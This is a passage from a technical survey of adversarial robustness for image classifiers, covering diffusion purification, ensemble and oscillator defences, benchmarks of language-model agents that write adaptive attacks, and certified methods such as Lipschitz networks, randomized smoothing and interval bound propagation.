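Diffusion purification changes the image and leaves the classifier alone. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known version, DiffPure, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. It adds random noise to the image, uses a diffusion model to remove the noise step by step, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. With pixel values rescaled to run from −1 to 1, the first stage is

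noisy image = √s × image + √(1 − s) × noise

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the image survives, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

If s is 0.9, for example, the image keeps 95% of its contrast and the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. An adversarial perturbation of 8/255 is about 0.06 on this scale, so the noise is about five times as strong and masks it. The diffusion model then generates a plausible clean picture. Too little noise leaves part of the perturbation in place, while too much may cause the diffusion model itself to turn the horse into a deer.

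DiffPure needs no adversarial training and works with any classifier, though every prediction requires many passes through a diffusion model. Its best reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 71.29%, almost five points above the 2022 RobustBench record. RobustBench could not list DiffPure because it uses random noise.

An attacker who knows about the purification has to differentiate through the whole chain of denoising steps to get its gradient. Storing every intermediate result takes a lot of memory. DiffPure's original evaluation avoided this by recomputing those results in reverse order, which introduces numerical errors. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) instead used PGD with more accurate gradients averaged over many random runs. When the full chain was too long, they computed gradients through a version with fewer denoising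 steps. DiffPure's robust accuracy fell from 71% to about 51%.

Lee and Kim also proposed their own purification method, which scored 70.47% under the version of AutoAttack for random defences but about 56% under their attack. That version overestimated robust accuracy by about 15 to 20 points for both methods. It averages gradients over random runs, which does not help enough if each gradient is wrong.

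Averaging gradients over random runs can weaken an attack on purification. Suppose that brightening a pixel helps the attacker in half of the runs and darkening it helps in the other half. The gradients cancel, so the attack leaves the pixel unchanged, although either change would often succeed. DiffHammer, an attack published in 2024, finds groups of runs that share a weakness and targets those. It also tests each altered image several times, as a real attacker could.

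Talluri describes another re-evaluation, DiffBreak, which supplied correct gradients for the purification process and found that the defence's robustness collapsed. Purifying each image several times and taking a majority vote did not prevent the collapse. According to Talluri, DiffHammer independently confirmed the result, and the earlier scores were too high because the tests used approximate gradients and too few random runs. So Lee and Kim's 51% is probably still an overestimate.

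### Combining resolutions and layers

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) gave the network several copies of each image at different resolutions, with random noise and small shifts, stacked into a single input. They also trained a simple classifier on the features of each of several layers and combined their predictions. An attack that causes errors at the last layer often leaves the classifiers on earlier layers fairly accurate, so a suitable vote might still give the right answer.

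An ordinary average would not work well, because an attacker could push one layer's score high enough to outweigh the others. The CrossMax rule instead subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers, and then takes a middle value, such as the median, for each class.

Here is an example with a picture of a cat, in which the attacker has taken over layer C:

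| | Cat | Dog | Cat, after subtraction | Dog, after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Layer B | 3 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Layer C | 0 | 20 | −20 | 0 |
| Average | 1.7 | 7.3 | | |
| Median | | | 0 | −1 |

The average gives "dog" and the median gives "cat". But the median also hides information from an attack, because its value for each class comes from a single layer and small changes to the other layers' scores don't affect it. The gradient therefore doesn't direct the attack toward those other layers, even if fooling one more of them would change the outcome.

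Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, without adversarial training. Adding some adversarial training raised the scores to about 78% and 51%, well above the records at the time. They also observed that adversarial perturbations for their models looked to people like the target class, rather than like noise, as they usually do for ordinary networks. This seemed to be a sign of real robustness and useful gradients.

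Within months, however, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) traced severe gradient masking to both the randomness and the voting rule in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*. They used only standard adaptive techniques to reduce robust accuracy from 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 to less than 15% on each. Perturbations that make sense to a person are therefore weak evidence that an attack has found the worst permitted change.

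The defence lost far more of its score than *MeanSparse* did, partly because the version attacked had no adversarially trained weights to provide robustness once the attacker got around the masking.

### A network of oscillators

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) also reports high robustness without adversarial training, using a newer defence called Oscillatory Predictive Learning. The defence combines an unusual network with an unusual pretraining method.

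In this network, which builds on an earlier design called AKOrN, the basic units are arrows of length one that can rotate. Each arrow x changes in steps:

new x = normalise( x + Ωx + P(y + sum of J × x′) )

Here Ω is a learned rotation, y is the input from the image, and J stands for the learned weights on the neighbouring arrows x′. P removes the part of its input that points along x, leaving only the part that would turn the arrow. Normalising then restores the arrow's length to one.

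For example, take an arrow pointing right, (1, 0), with no rotation of its own. If the image and the neighbours together contribute (1, 1), P reduces this to (0, 1). Adding that to the arrow gives (1, 1), which is then normalised, so the arrow points 45 degrees upwards. The hope is that if a perturbation disturbs a few arrows, their neighbours will pull them back, so it will have little effect.

Each of the network's three blocks takes three such steps, starting from random directions. During pretraining, which uses no labels, the network receives several altered views of an image and learns to predict its features for one view from another. It then trains on labelled images in the ordinary way. The whole process takes about 1/358 of the computation used to train the record network of Bartoldson and colleagues.

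Habibi and colleagues tested the two ingredients separately on CIFAR-10, using the version of AutoAttack for random defences at 8/255:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 82.17% | 0.31% |
| ResNet-50 with the pretraining | 82.04% | 0.17% |
| Oscillator network | 84.99% | 64.98% |
| Oscillator network with the pretraining | 86.81% | 76.63% |

The last figure is an average over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.76 points. On CIFAR-100, the method scored 50.44%. Both scores are well above the RobustBench records of 73.71% and 42.67%, but the records come from a different test.

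### What the oscillator network's attacks show

The version of AutoAttack for random defences leaves out FAB and Square Attack and runs only two forms of Auto-PGD, here with gradients averaged over 20 random draws per step. Habibi and colleagues therefore tried several other attacks under the same l-infinity limit:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack for random defences | 76.63% |
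| PGD, 10 steps | 79.80% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 76.10% |
| Square Attack | 81.81% |
| PGD images made against a separate ResNet-50 | 70.59% |

PGD gets stronger with more steps, and Square Attack does worse than the gradient attacks. Both results are expected from a network with informative gradients, and Habibi and colleagues present them as evidence against gradient masking.

In the last row, by contrast, the attacker built the images without using the oscillator network, yet they fooled it more often than attacks that had full access. This is one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed in 2018. Every successful attack also gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. On this evidence, the network's robust accuracy is at most about 70.6%, which is below the RobustBench record. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that the result suggests stronger adaptive attacks could lower the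 score further.

Combining the published attacks might already do so. The transferred images lowered the network's accuracy by about 16 points, and AutoAttack lowered it by about 10. If the two attacks succeeded on entirely different images, the network would classify only about 60% of the test set correctly under both. If the transferred attack succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did, the figure would be 70.6%. An image usually counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack, so the combined figure would be the fair one to report.

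The results on the transferred images also make it less clear how much pretraining helps. Pretraining raised the oscillator network's robust accuracy by 11.65 points under AutoAttack, but by only 3.54 points against the transferred images, from 67.05% to 70.59%. Without pretraining, the full-access attack was stronger than the transferred images, as expected. One possible explanation is that pretraining made the gradients harder to use as well as making the network somewhat more robust.

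The results also depend heavily on small details. The arrows in the robust networks have two dimensions. With four dimensions, clean accuracy rose to 92.06% and robust accuracy fell to 0.03%. Habibi and colleagues suggest that two-dimensional arrows are so tightly coupled that an attacker cannot move them independently. Another possible explanation is that attacks can follow the gradients of only the four-dimensional network. In a table of further experiments, two runs with identical settings have robust accuracies of 75.85% and 30.13%.

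Several tests that need fairly little computation would help show whether the robustness is real or due to gradient masking. One is to make adversarial images against the four-dimensional network, whose gradients clearly work, and try them on the two-dimensional one. Because the two networks are so similar, these images might transfer better than images made against a ResNet-50.

Another test would be to run the standard AutoAttack, with all four attacks, on a version of the network without randomness. Habibi and colleagues trained such a version, which starts from fixed directions, and report 76.81% robust accuracy for it, so the score does not depend on random starts. They do not report running this test on it. The result would be much easier to compare with RobustBench's scores, but an adaptive attack would still be needed, for example one that uses a smoother calculation in place of the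 arrow updates when computing gradients.

### Language models as attackers

An expert may need days to design an adaptive attack, so many defences never face one. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can do this work unaided. It contains 75 implementations of defences for image classifiers. Of these, 51 are real research code, and 24 come from a self-study course and are simplified versions of published defences.

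To collect real defences, Carlini and colleagues searched 612,495 papers and found 211 that described sufficiently different defences and had public code. They could not get most of that code to run, even after several hours of work, which left 46 papers.

For each defence, the language model may use the paper, the code, a working version of the classifier, the perturbation limit and 1,000 images. It must alter the images within that limit, by any method. A program then measures the defence's accuracy on the altered images. The attack succeeds if accuracy falls below half of the defence's accuracy on the original images, which averages 85.8% across the defences.

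General-purpose coding agents of the time broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that works in four stages. It gets the classifier running in a standard form, makes it differentiable, tries the fast gradient sign method to check that the gradient is useful, and then extends that attack to PGD.

The agent's success depended on the language model behind it. The lower two rows come from the July 2025 conference version, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*:

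| Language model | Course exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises, which used tidy teaching code, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences. Exercise results were therefore a poor guide to how well a model would do on research code.

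Most of the failures came in the early steps. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent got 31 of the 51 real defences running in the required form and made 22 of them differentiable. The fast gradient sign method worked on 13 and PGD on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. A more fundamental obstacle was gradient masking, which the agent never found a way around.

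These scores are from models released by mid-2025, and no results for 2026 models appear to have been published. Language models have improved greatly since then, especially at working with large and messy code, which caused many of the failures, so current agents would probably do much better than 37%.

### What automated attacks would change

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks could not be automated, because no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences they studied. A language model can read each defence's code and design a different attack for it, so it does not need a single strategy. In tests by Carlini and colleagues, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the language model.

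At that price, every new leaderboard entry could face an adaptive attack. Many RobustBench entries have the same AutoAttack score and best known score, and that match would then be more informative. The leaderboard could also accept randomised defences and purification methods, which it now excludes.

Anyone could check the agent's attack without trusting the language model's judgement. For a defence without randomness, the agent could publish its altered images, and others could test whether the images stay within epsilon and fool the classifier. Checking an attack on a random defence would take many runs per image, but would still be far easier than finding the attack.

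A leaderboard would need a finer measure of success than *AutoAdvExBench* uses, which is a threshold of half the model's clean accuracy. That threshold is never more than 50%, so Lee and Kim's attack, which left DiffPure with about 51% accuracy, would count as a failure. The attack that removed two points from the *MeanSparse* record and changed the order at the top of the leaderboard would also count as a failure. For such small corrections, the useful result is the lowest accuracy that any attack reaches.

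An agent's failure to break a defence would also be weaker evidence than its success. The agent might have failed because a library was outdated or because it ran out of time, and a better model might succeed a few months later. Organisers would have to record which agent attacked each entry and how much computation it used. They would also have to attack old entries again whenever they adopted a stronger agent, since new defences would otherwise face a harder test than old ones.

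## Proven guarantees of robustness

A better attack can lower a model's measured robust accuracy but not its certified accuracy, which is proven. Most current certified results come from Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing, which give guarantees under the l2 norm, and from interval bound propagation, which gives them under l-infinity.

### Networks that cannot stretch distances

A network is K-Lipschitz if its output never moves more than K times as far as its input. Suppose K is 1 and an attacker moves the image by an l2 distance r. The list of class scores then moves by at most r. In the worst case, the top score falls by r/√2 and the runner-up rises by r/√2, so the gap between them shrinks by √2 × r. The answer cannot change until the gap reaches zero, which gives

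safe radius = (top score − second-highest score) / (√2 × K)

If K is 1 and a picture scores 1.2 for "horse" and 0.7 for "deer", the safe radius is 0.5/√2, or about 0.35. Papers on Lipschitz networks usually test at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. This picture would count as certified at 0.14 and 0.28 but not at 0.42.

The hard part is finding a small K that provably holds. Multiplying each layer's limit gives a valid K for the whole network, but often one too large to be useful. If each of 32 layers can at most double a distance, the product is about four billion. The real network may stretch distances far less, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most. Orthogonal matrices solve this problem because they rotate or reflect their input without changing any length, so a stack of them has a K of exactly 1.

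Keeping matrices orthogonal during training used to take a lot of extra computation, and most Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million weights. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, reached two billion by changing how the matrices are updated. An ordinary gradient step would leave a matrix X slightly non-orthogonal. LipNeXt multiplies it by a small rotation instead:

X ← X × exp(Δ)

The update Δ has a form whose matrix exponential is always a rotation. Computing that exponential exactly is slow, so for very small updates LipNeXt approximates it as I + Δ + Δ²/2, where I is the identity matrix. In two dimensions, a turn of 0.01 radians computed this way changes lengths by about one part in a billion. These errors build up over many steps, so LipNeXt replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after each pass through the data.

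A network also has to combine information from neighbouring parts of the picture, which convolutional networks do with small filters. Hu and colleagues proved that a filter applied to a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if it has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the picture, so LipNeXt uses shifts instead of convolutions. It shifts one sixteenth of the channels by one position in each of four directions and uses orthogonal matrices to mix them with the rest. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting every channel gave 79.0%, perhaps because the network lost information about position.

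### What LipNeXt certifies

The table compares LipNeXt with BRONet, a 2025 network built from orthogonal convolutions. The figures are for CIFAR-10, in percent:

| Network | Weights | Synthetic images | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
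| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

At a radius of 108/255, synthetic images raised certified accuracy by about 12 points for both designs. The largest LipNeXt has 7.5 times as many weights as BRONet but leads it by only 1.3 points. Most of the recent gain at this radius therefore came from the extra images, as it did for adversarial training. The new design helps more on unaltered images, where LipNeXt leads by 5.5 points. Without synthetic images, the larger LipNeXt certified fewer images than the smaller one at 72/255 and 108/255, which Hu and colleagues attribute to robust overfitting.

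On ImageNet, the two-billion-weight LipNeXt network certifies 22.4% of images at a radius of 1. LiResNet, an earlier Lipschitz network with only 51 million weights, certified 14.2%. Hu and colleagues trained a second LipNeXt network of the same size for the smaller radius of 36/255, and it certifies 41.2%. BRONet, which has 86 million weights, reached 40.7% at that radius when trained with synthetic images, which LipNeXt did not use on ImageNet.

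Clean accuracy is the main weakness. The network trained for radius 1 correctly classifies only 41.0% of unaltered ImageNet pictures, compared with about 76% for an ordinary ResNet-50. However, it needs only one run per image to give both an answer and a guarantee.

### A vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing puts no restrictions on the network. It adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker must move the image to change the result of the vote:

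R = σ/2 × ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

R is the safe l2 radius, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the winner and the runner-up. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. In practice, researchers assume the worst about the runner-up and give it all the remaining votes, which simplifies the formula to

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A)

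With noise of 0.5 and a 90% vote for "horse", Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the safe radius is 0.64. If the runner-up had only 5% of the vote, the full formula would give a radius of 0.73.

The worst case that fits a 90% vote for "horse" is a flat boundary with "horse" on one side. For 10% of the noisy copies to land beyond it, the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations of the noise from the image, which is 0.64. An attacker who moves the image that distance straight towards the boundary ties the vote, because half of the copies then land on each side. With any other arrangement of the classes, the attacker must move the image at least as far. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

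The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, noise of 0.5 has a typical l2 length of 194, about 300 times the safe radius in the example. An ordinary classifier does poorly on such pictures, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy ones. More noise extends the guarantee but destroys more detail. These are their results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with the best noise level for each radius:

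| Radius | Noise | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

### Statistical confidence and its cost

Nobody can compute the vote shares exactly, because there are infinitely many noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues classify 100 copies to guess the winner, then another 100,000 to estimate its share. They then calculate a lower limit on the true share, with 99.9% confidence, and use it in the formula. If the classifier labels 90,000 of the 100,000 copies "horse", the certified radius is 0.63 instead of 0.64. With 900 of 1,000 copies, it would be about 0.56.

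The confidence calculation also limits the certified radius to about 3.8 times the noise level, even if all 100,000 copies agree, so noise of 0.25 cannot certify a radius of 1.

Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so a test of 10,000 images would produce at most ten wrong certificates on average, which hardly affects the score. Hu and colleagues argue that even this risk is too high for security-critical uses. The guarantee applies to the ideal vote over all possible noise, but a classifier in everyday use takes a smaller vote and declines to answer if the result is close. An attacker who stays within the safe radius can't change the winner of the ideal vote but may be able to make it close, so that the classifier often gives no answer.

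Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, using a single graphics card. At that speed, certifying the whole CIFAR-10 test set would take about 42 hours, and the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take two months. Cohen and colleagues certified only 500 ImageNet images, so their 49% score has a standard error of about 2.2 points. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer noisy copies of the image. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier gave no prediction for 12% of images.

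### Adding a diffusion denoiser

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) avoids training a classifier on noisy images. It passes each noisy copy through a diffusion model that removes the noise, then through an ordinary classifier. Cohen and colleagues' formula applies unchanged because the denoiser and classifier together count as the network that votes. DiffPure also cleans images with a diffusion model, but it offers no proof of robustness.

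A single denoising step gave higher accuracy than many steps and took less time. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the first step already uses all the information in the noisy picture, and that each further step adds a little new noise and makes the denoiser fill in details that the picture doesn't determine.

The next table shows their certified accuracies in percent, together with the best earlier results that they list:

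| Dataset and radius | Diffusion denoiser | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 79.3 | 74.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 65.5 | 63.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 35.5 | 39.8 |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 71.1 | 57.0 |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 54.3 | 44.6 |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | 29.5 | 30.4 |
| ImageNet, 3.0 | 13.1 | 23.4 |

The method works best at small radii, where the noise leaves enough of the picture for the denoiser to restore it. Part of the gain probably comes from better classifiers. The ImageNet classifier has 88.6% accuracy on ordinary pictures, and the CIFAR-10 one was pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Certification is still slow. At the reported speed of 825 CIFAR-10 images per second, 100,000 noisy copies take about two minutes per test image, or two weeks for the whole test set on one data-centre chip.

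### Smoothing results from 2025 and 2026

A single noise level cannot suit every image, since low noise limits the largest radius and high noise makes some pictures unrecognisable. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, choose the level separately for each image. An attacker could then try to alter the choice of noise level instead of the answer. They prove that the usual certificate still holds as long as the chosen level stays the same everywhere within the certified radius. They guarantee this by choosing the level with a second smoothed classifier, whose classes are noise levels. If the noise level is certified to a radius of 0.9 and the answer to 0.6, the image is certified to 0.6.

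The extra classifier increases computation by about 60%. Compared with earlier methods that adapt the noise to the image, Sun and colleagues report relative improvements of 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% on CIFAR-10 at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. A relative improvement of 15.6% would raise a certified accuracy of 50% to 57.8%. On ImageNet, they report gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5.

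Other researchers have tried to reduce the number of runs. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) run the network once and calculate how noise would spread through it, treating most of the network as linear near the image. They then sample from the resulting distribution of class probabilities, which takes very little computation. They report certification almost ten times as fast on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and up to 494 times as fast on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi.

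The faster method's guarantee has a weaker basis because real networks are not linear over distances as large as the noise, so the calculated vote share can differ from the true one. The confidence limit covers the error from sampling the approximate distribution, but not the error in the approximation itself. A certificate from 100,000 real runs doesn't have this approximation error.

### Smoothing compared with Lipschitz networks

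Smoothing certifies many more ImageNet images than Lipschitz networks do. At a radius of 1, Carlini and colleagues certified 54.3%, compared with 22.4% for LipNeXt. The diffusion model and extra training data explain only part of this lead, since Cohen and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached 37% in 2019 with about 26 million weights and no denoiser.

In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consider both methods too demanding for many uses and propose a different guarantee. An attacked image that has only just crossed into the wrong class must have a small gap between its top two scores, because the Lipschitz limit prevents the gap from growing quickly. A defender who rejects every image with a small gap will therefore catch all successful attacks within the radius, but will also reject unaltered images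 whose top two scores are close. For one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the detector rejected 32.2% of clean images at a radius of 0.5. This test used an estimated Lipschitz limit, which guarantees only some of the rejections.

### Pushing ranges through the network

Interval bound propagation starts with a range for every pixel value and works out, layer by layer, the range that each number in the network could take. If a layer multiplies its input by weights W and adds b, the rule is

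new centre = W × old centre + b

new half-width = |W| × old half-width

where |W| is W with all its signs made positive. An activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero simply acts on both ends of the range. At the end, the method has proved the image safe if the correct class's score stays above every other score throughout the calculated ranges.

A toy network with one pixel value p shows how the ranges become too wide. The score for "horse" is p and the score for "deer" is p − 10, so "horse" always wins by 10. Suppose p is 100 and an attacker can change it by up to 8. The horse score then ranges from 92 to 108 and the deer score from 82 to 98. Interval propagation treats the two ranges as independent, so its lower bound on the horse score minus the deer score is 92 − 98 = −6, and it fails to prove that "horse" always wins. If the attacker can change p by only 4, the lower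 bound is 96 − 94 = 2 and the proof succeeds.

This error grows with every layer, so the method proves almost nothing about an ordinary deep network. Researchers therefore train networks to keep the ranges narrow, by minimising the loss at the worst end of the calculated ranges. They then test the trained network with a more exact verifier, which splits the problem into cases by which activations are on or off and computes tighter ranges for each case. The number of cases can grow exponentially with network size, so the verifier may run out of time, and the image then counts as uncertified.

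Training on the full ranges makes a network overly cautious and lowers its clean accuracy. Newer methods relax this in different ways. SABR, from 2023, propagates ranges only for a small box around an adversarial image found by PGD. MTL-IBP, from 2024, uses a weighted average of two losses:

loss = α × (loss from the ranges) + (1 − α) × (loss under PGD)

In MTL-IBP, setting α to 1 gives interval training and setting it to 0 gives adversarial training. The MTL-IBP paper reported 35.44% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 53.35% clean accuracy. A well-tuned version of plain interval training had already reached 34.97% certified accuracy in 2021.

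### How much of the progress was tuning

In *CTBench*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) suspected that newer methods looked better partly because researchers had compared them with poorly tuned older ones. They put the main methods into one code library, corrected earlier code's errors in a normalisation step, and tuned the training settings for each method. Almost all scores rose, and the advantage of newer methods shrank when epsilon was large.

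Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) extended the search in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. A researcher can usually gain certified accuracy by giving up clean accuracy, so comparing methods at one setting each can be misleading. Their software tried 300 settings per method on each benchmark and kept those that no other setting beat on both measures. The table compares the certified accuracy (in percent) that earlier publications reported on CIFAR-10 with the highest figure that Kaulen and colleagues list. CROWN-IBP is a 2020 method that calculates tighter ranges for the final layer.

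| Method | 2/255, earlier | 2/255, retuned | 8/255, earlier | 8/255, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP (2020) | 53.97 | 60.94 | 33.38 | 34.41 |
| Interval training (2021 version) | 52.85 | 55.99 | 34.97 | 35.35 |
| SABR (2023) | 62.84 | 64.44 | 35.13 | 34.96 |
| MTL-IBP (2024) | 63.24 | 64.54 | 35.44 | 35.27 |

At an epsilon of 2/255, CROWN-IBP originally trailed MTL-IBP by 9.3 points. After retuning, it trails by 3.6, so more than half of the apparent progress since 2020 came from tuning. But the newer methods are still clearly better at this epsilon, and plain interval training remains more than eight points behind.

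At 8/255, the certified scores of all four methods are within one point of each other. Repeated training runs can vary by about half a point, so these scores show no clear progress since 2021. The newer methods do keep more clean accuracy. The retuned MTL-IBP network classifies 54.18% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 50.98% for interval training.

Even these scores are probably too high, because Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's usual practice of choosing settings by their results on the test images. When they instead chose settings using a held-out fifth of the training images, the results were almost always worse, though having fewer images to train on may explain part of the drop.

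### Why certified accuracy is lower than attacked accuracy

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy is about 35% and the RobustBench record under attack is 73.71%. Mao and colleagues measured certified and attacked accuracy on the same networks, and also trained the same small architecture adversarially. Their results make it possible to divide the gap into parts:

| Network and test | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Increase from the row above |
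|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP network, by proof | 54.28% | 35.41% | – |
| Same network, under attack | 54.28% | 36.02% | 0.6 points |
| Same architecture, best adversarial training, under attack | 78.95% | 42.48% | 6.5 points |
| RobustBench record, under attack | 93.68% | 73.71% | 31.2 points |

Loose proofs account for at most 0.6 points of the gap in robust accuracy between a network trained to be certified and the record holder. The training that makes the proofs possible lowers robust accuracy by another 6.5 points and clean accuracy by almost 25 points. The remaining 31 points of the gap come mostly from the record holder's much larger network and its 300 million synthetic images.

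Loose proofs still underlie most of the gap, because they are why the special training and small networks are needed. When Mao and colleagues tried to certify the adversarially trained network directly, the verifier failed on all of the first ten images, with 1,000 seconds for each. They record the network's certified accuracy as approximately zero. A verifier that worked well on large adversarially trained networks would remove the need for special training and small networks.

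The proportions change with epsilon. At 2/255, the MTL-IBP network has 64.41% certified and 67.69% attacked accuracy, so proofs that failed or ran out of time account for up to 3.3 points of the gap. The best adversarially trained network of the same design reaches 72.42%, which is 4.7 points above the MTL-IBP network's attacked accuracy. On handwritten digits with an epsilon of 0.1, the best certified accuracy is 98.52% and the best attacked accuracy is 98.97%, a gap of only 0.45 points.

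The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 is smaller under l2. At a radius of 0.5, Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5%, about 19 points below the RobustBench record of 84.97%. The two figures come from different networks, and without the smoothed network's accuracy under attack, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the proof rather than from the networks themselves.

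A large enough l2 guarantee also covers smaller l-infinity changes. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 moves the image by an l2 distance of 0.43, so Carlini and colleagues' 65.5% certified accuracy at l2 radius 0.5 also holds at an l-infinity limit of 2/255. This is slightly higher than the best interval result of 64.54%, and the smoothed classifier has 91.2% clean accuracy. But it used extra training data, and its guarantee is statistical.

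This conversion does not help at RobustBench's l-infinity limits. On CIFAR-10, 8/255 corresponds to an l2 distance of 1.74, where smoothing would almost certainly score below 35%. On ImageNet, 4/255 corresponds to an l2 distance of 6.1, twice the largest radius in the smoothing results above. None of the three methods has come close to certifying a useful share of ImageNet images at that limit.

### Public boards for certified results

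Certified accuracy appears to have no public leaderboard as widely used as RobustBench. The first benchmark for certified robustness, published by Li and colleagues in 2023, covered both exact and statistical guarantees. Mao and colleagues call it outdated. The best certified accuracy it lists for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is 51%, but several methods had passed 62% by 2024.

CTBench is more recent and provides its code and trained networks, so others can check its scores. It covers only exact guarantees under l-infinity, which leaves out smoothing and LipNeXt. Kaulen and colleagues have beaten many of its results. For example, they raised the score at 1/255 from 27.73% to 30.67% on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and small pictures.

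Readers comparing smoothing methods have to use figures from individual papers. Mao and colleagues warn that these papers differ in network design, training, settings and noise, so the comparisons may be as unfair as those they found for interval methods. Many of the papers also certify 1,000 images or fewer. Lipschitz networks and smoothing use different standard radii on CIFAR-10, so the scores for LipNeXt (55.8% at 0.42) and Carlini and colleagues' smoothed classifier (65.5% at 0.5) come from separate tables. The smoothed classifier scores higher even though its radius is larger.

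## How high a robust accuracy is possible

The best published CIFAR-10 classifiers keep about 75% accuracy under attack at 8/255. A score of 100% is a sensible target only if the labelled object stays visible after every permitted change. The one study that has checked this on CIFAR-10 suggests that attacks can hide the object in 7% to 10% of the test images. If so, most of the best classifiers' errors are still avoidable.

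### Images that no longer show their label

Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their record-setting network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team classified the attacked versions at their own pace, in batches of 100, and marked their confidence in each answer as low or high. They did the same for the unaltered versions. GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, also classified the attacked versions.

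On average, the three people classified about 1,675 of the 2,629 attacked images correctly, or 64%. Their accuracy was 25% lower than on the unaltered versions, and each person's accuracy fell by at least 21%. GPT-4 got 1,160 right, or 44%.

Because a correct answer can be a lucky guess, Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid only if two of the four judges classified it correctly or one did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images. About 39% of them were "deceptive", meaning that the attack had produced a clear picture of something else and most of the judges gave the same wrong answer as the network. For example, one picture of a horse came to look like a dog. The others were "ambiguous", with the object so warped or blurred that no class was clear.

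Suppose that people would also classify correctly the 7,371 attacked images that the network got right. The study's main figures then follow:

average human accuracy = (7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 = 90.46%

network's accuracy without invalid images = 7,371 / (10,000 − 727) = 79.49%

Without the invalid images, the human figure rises to 96.46%. The 90.46% is close to the scaling formula's limit for perfect synthetic images.

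### How far to trust the human estimate

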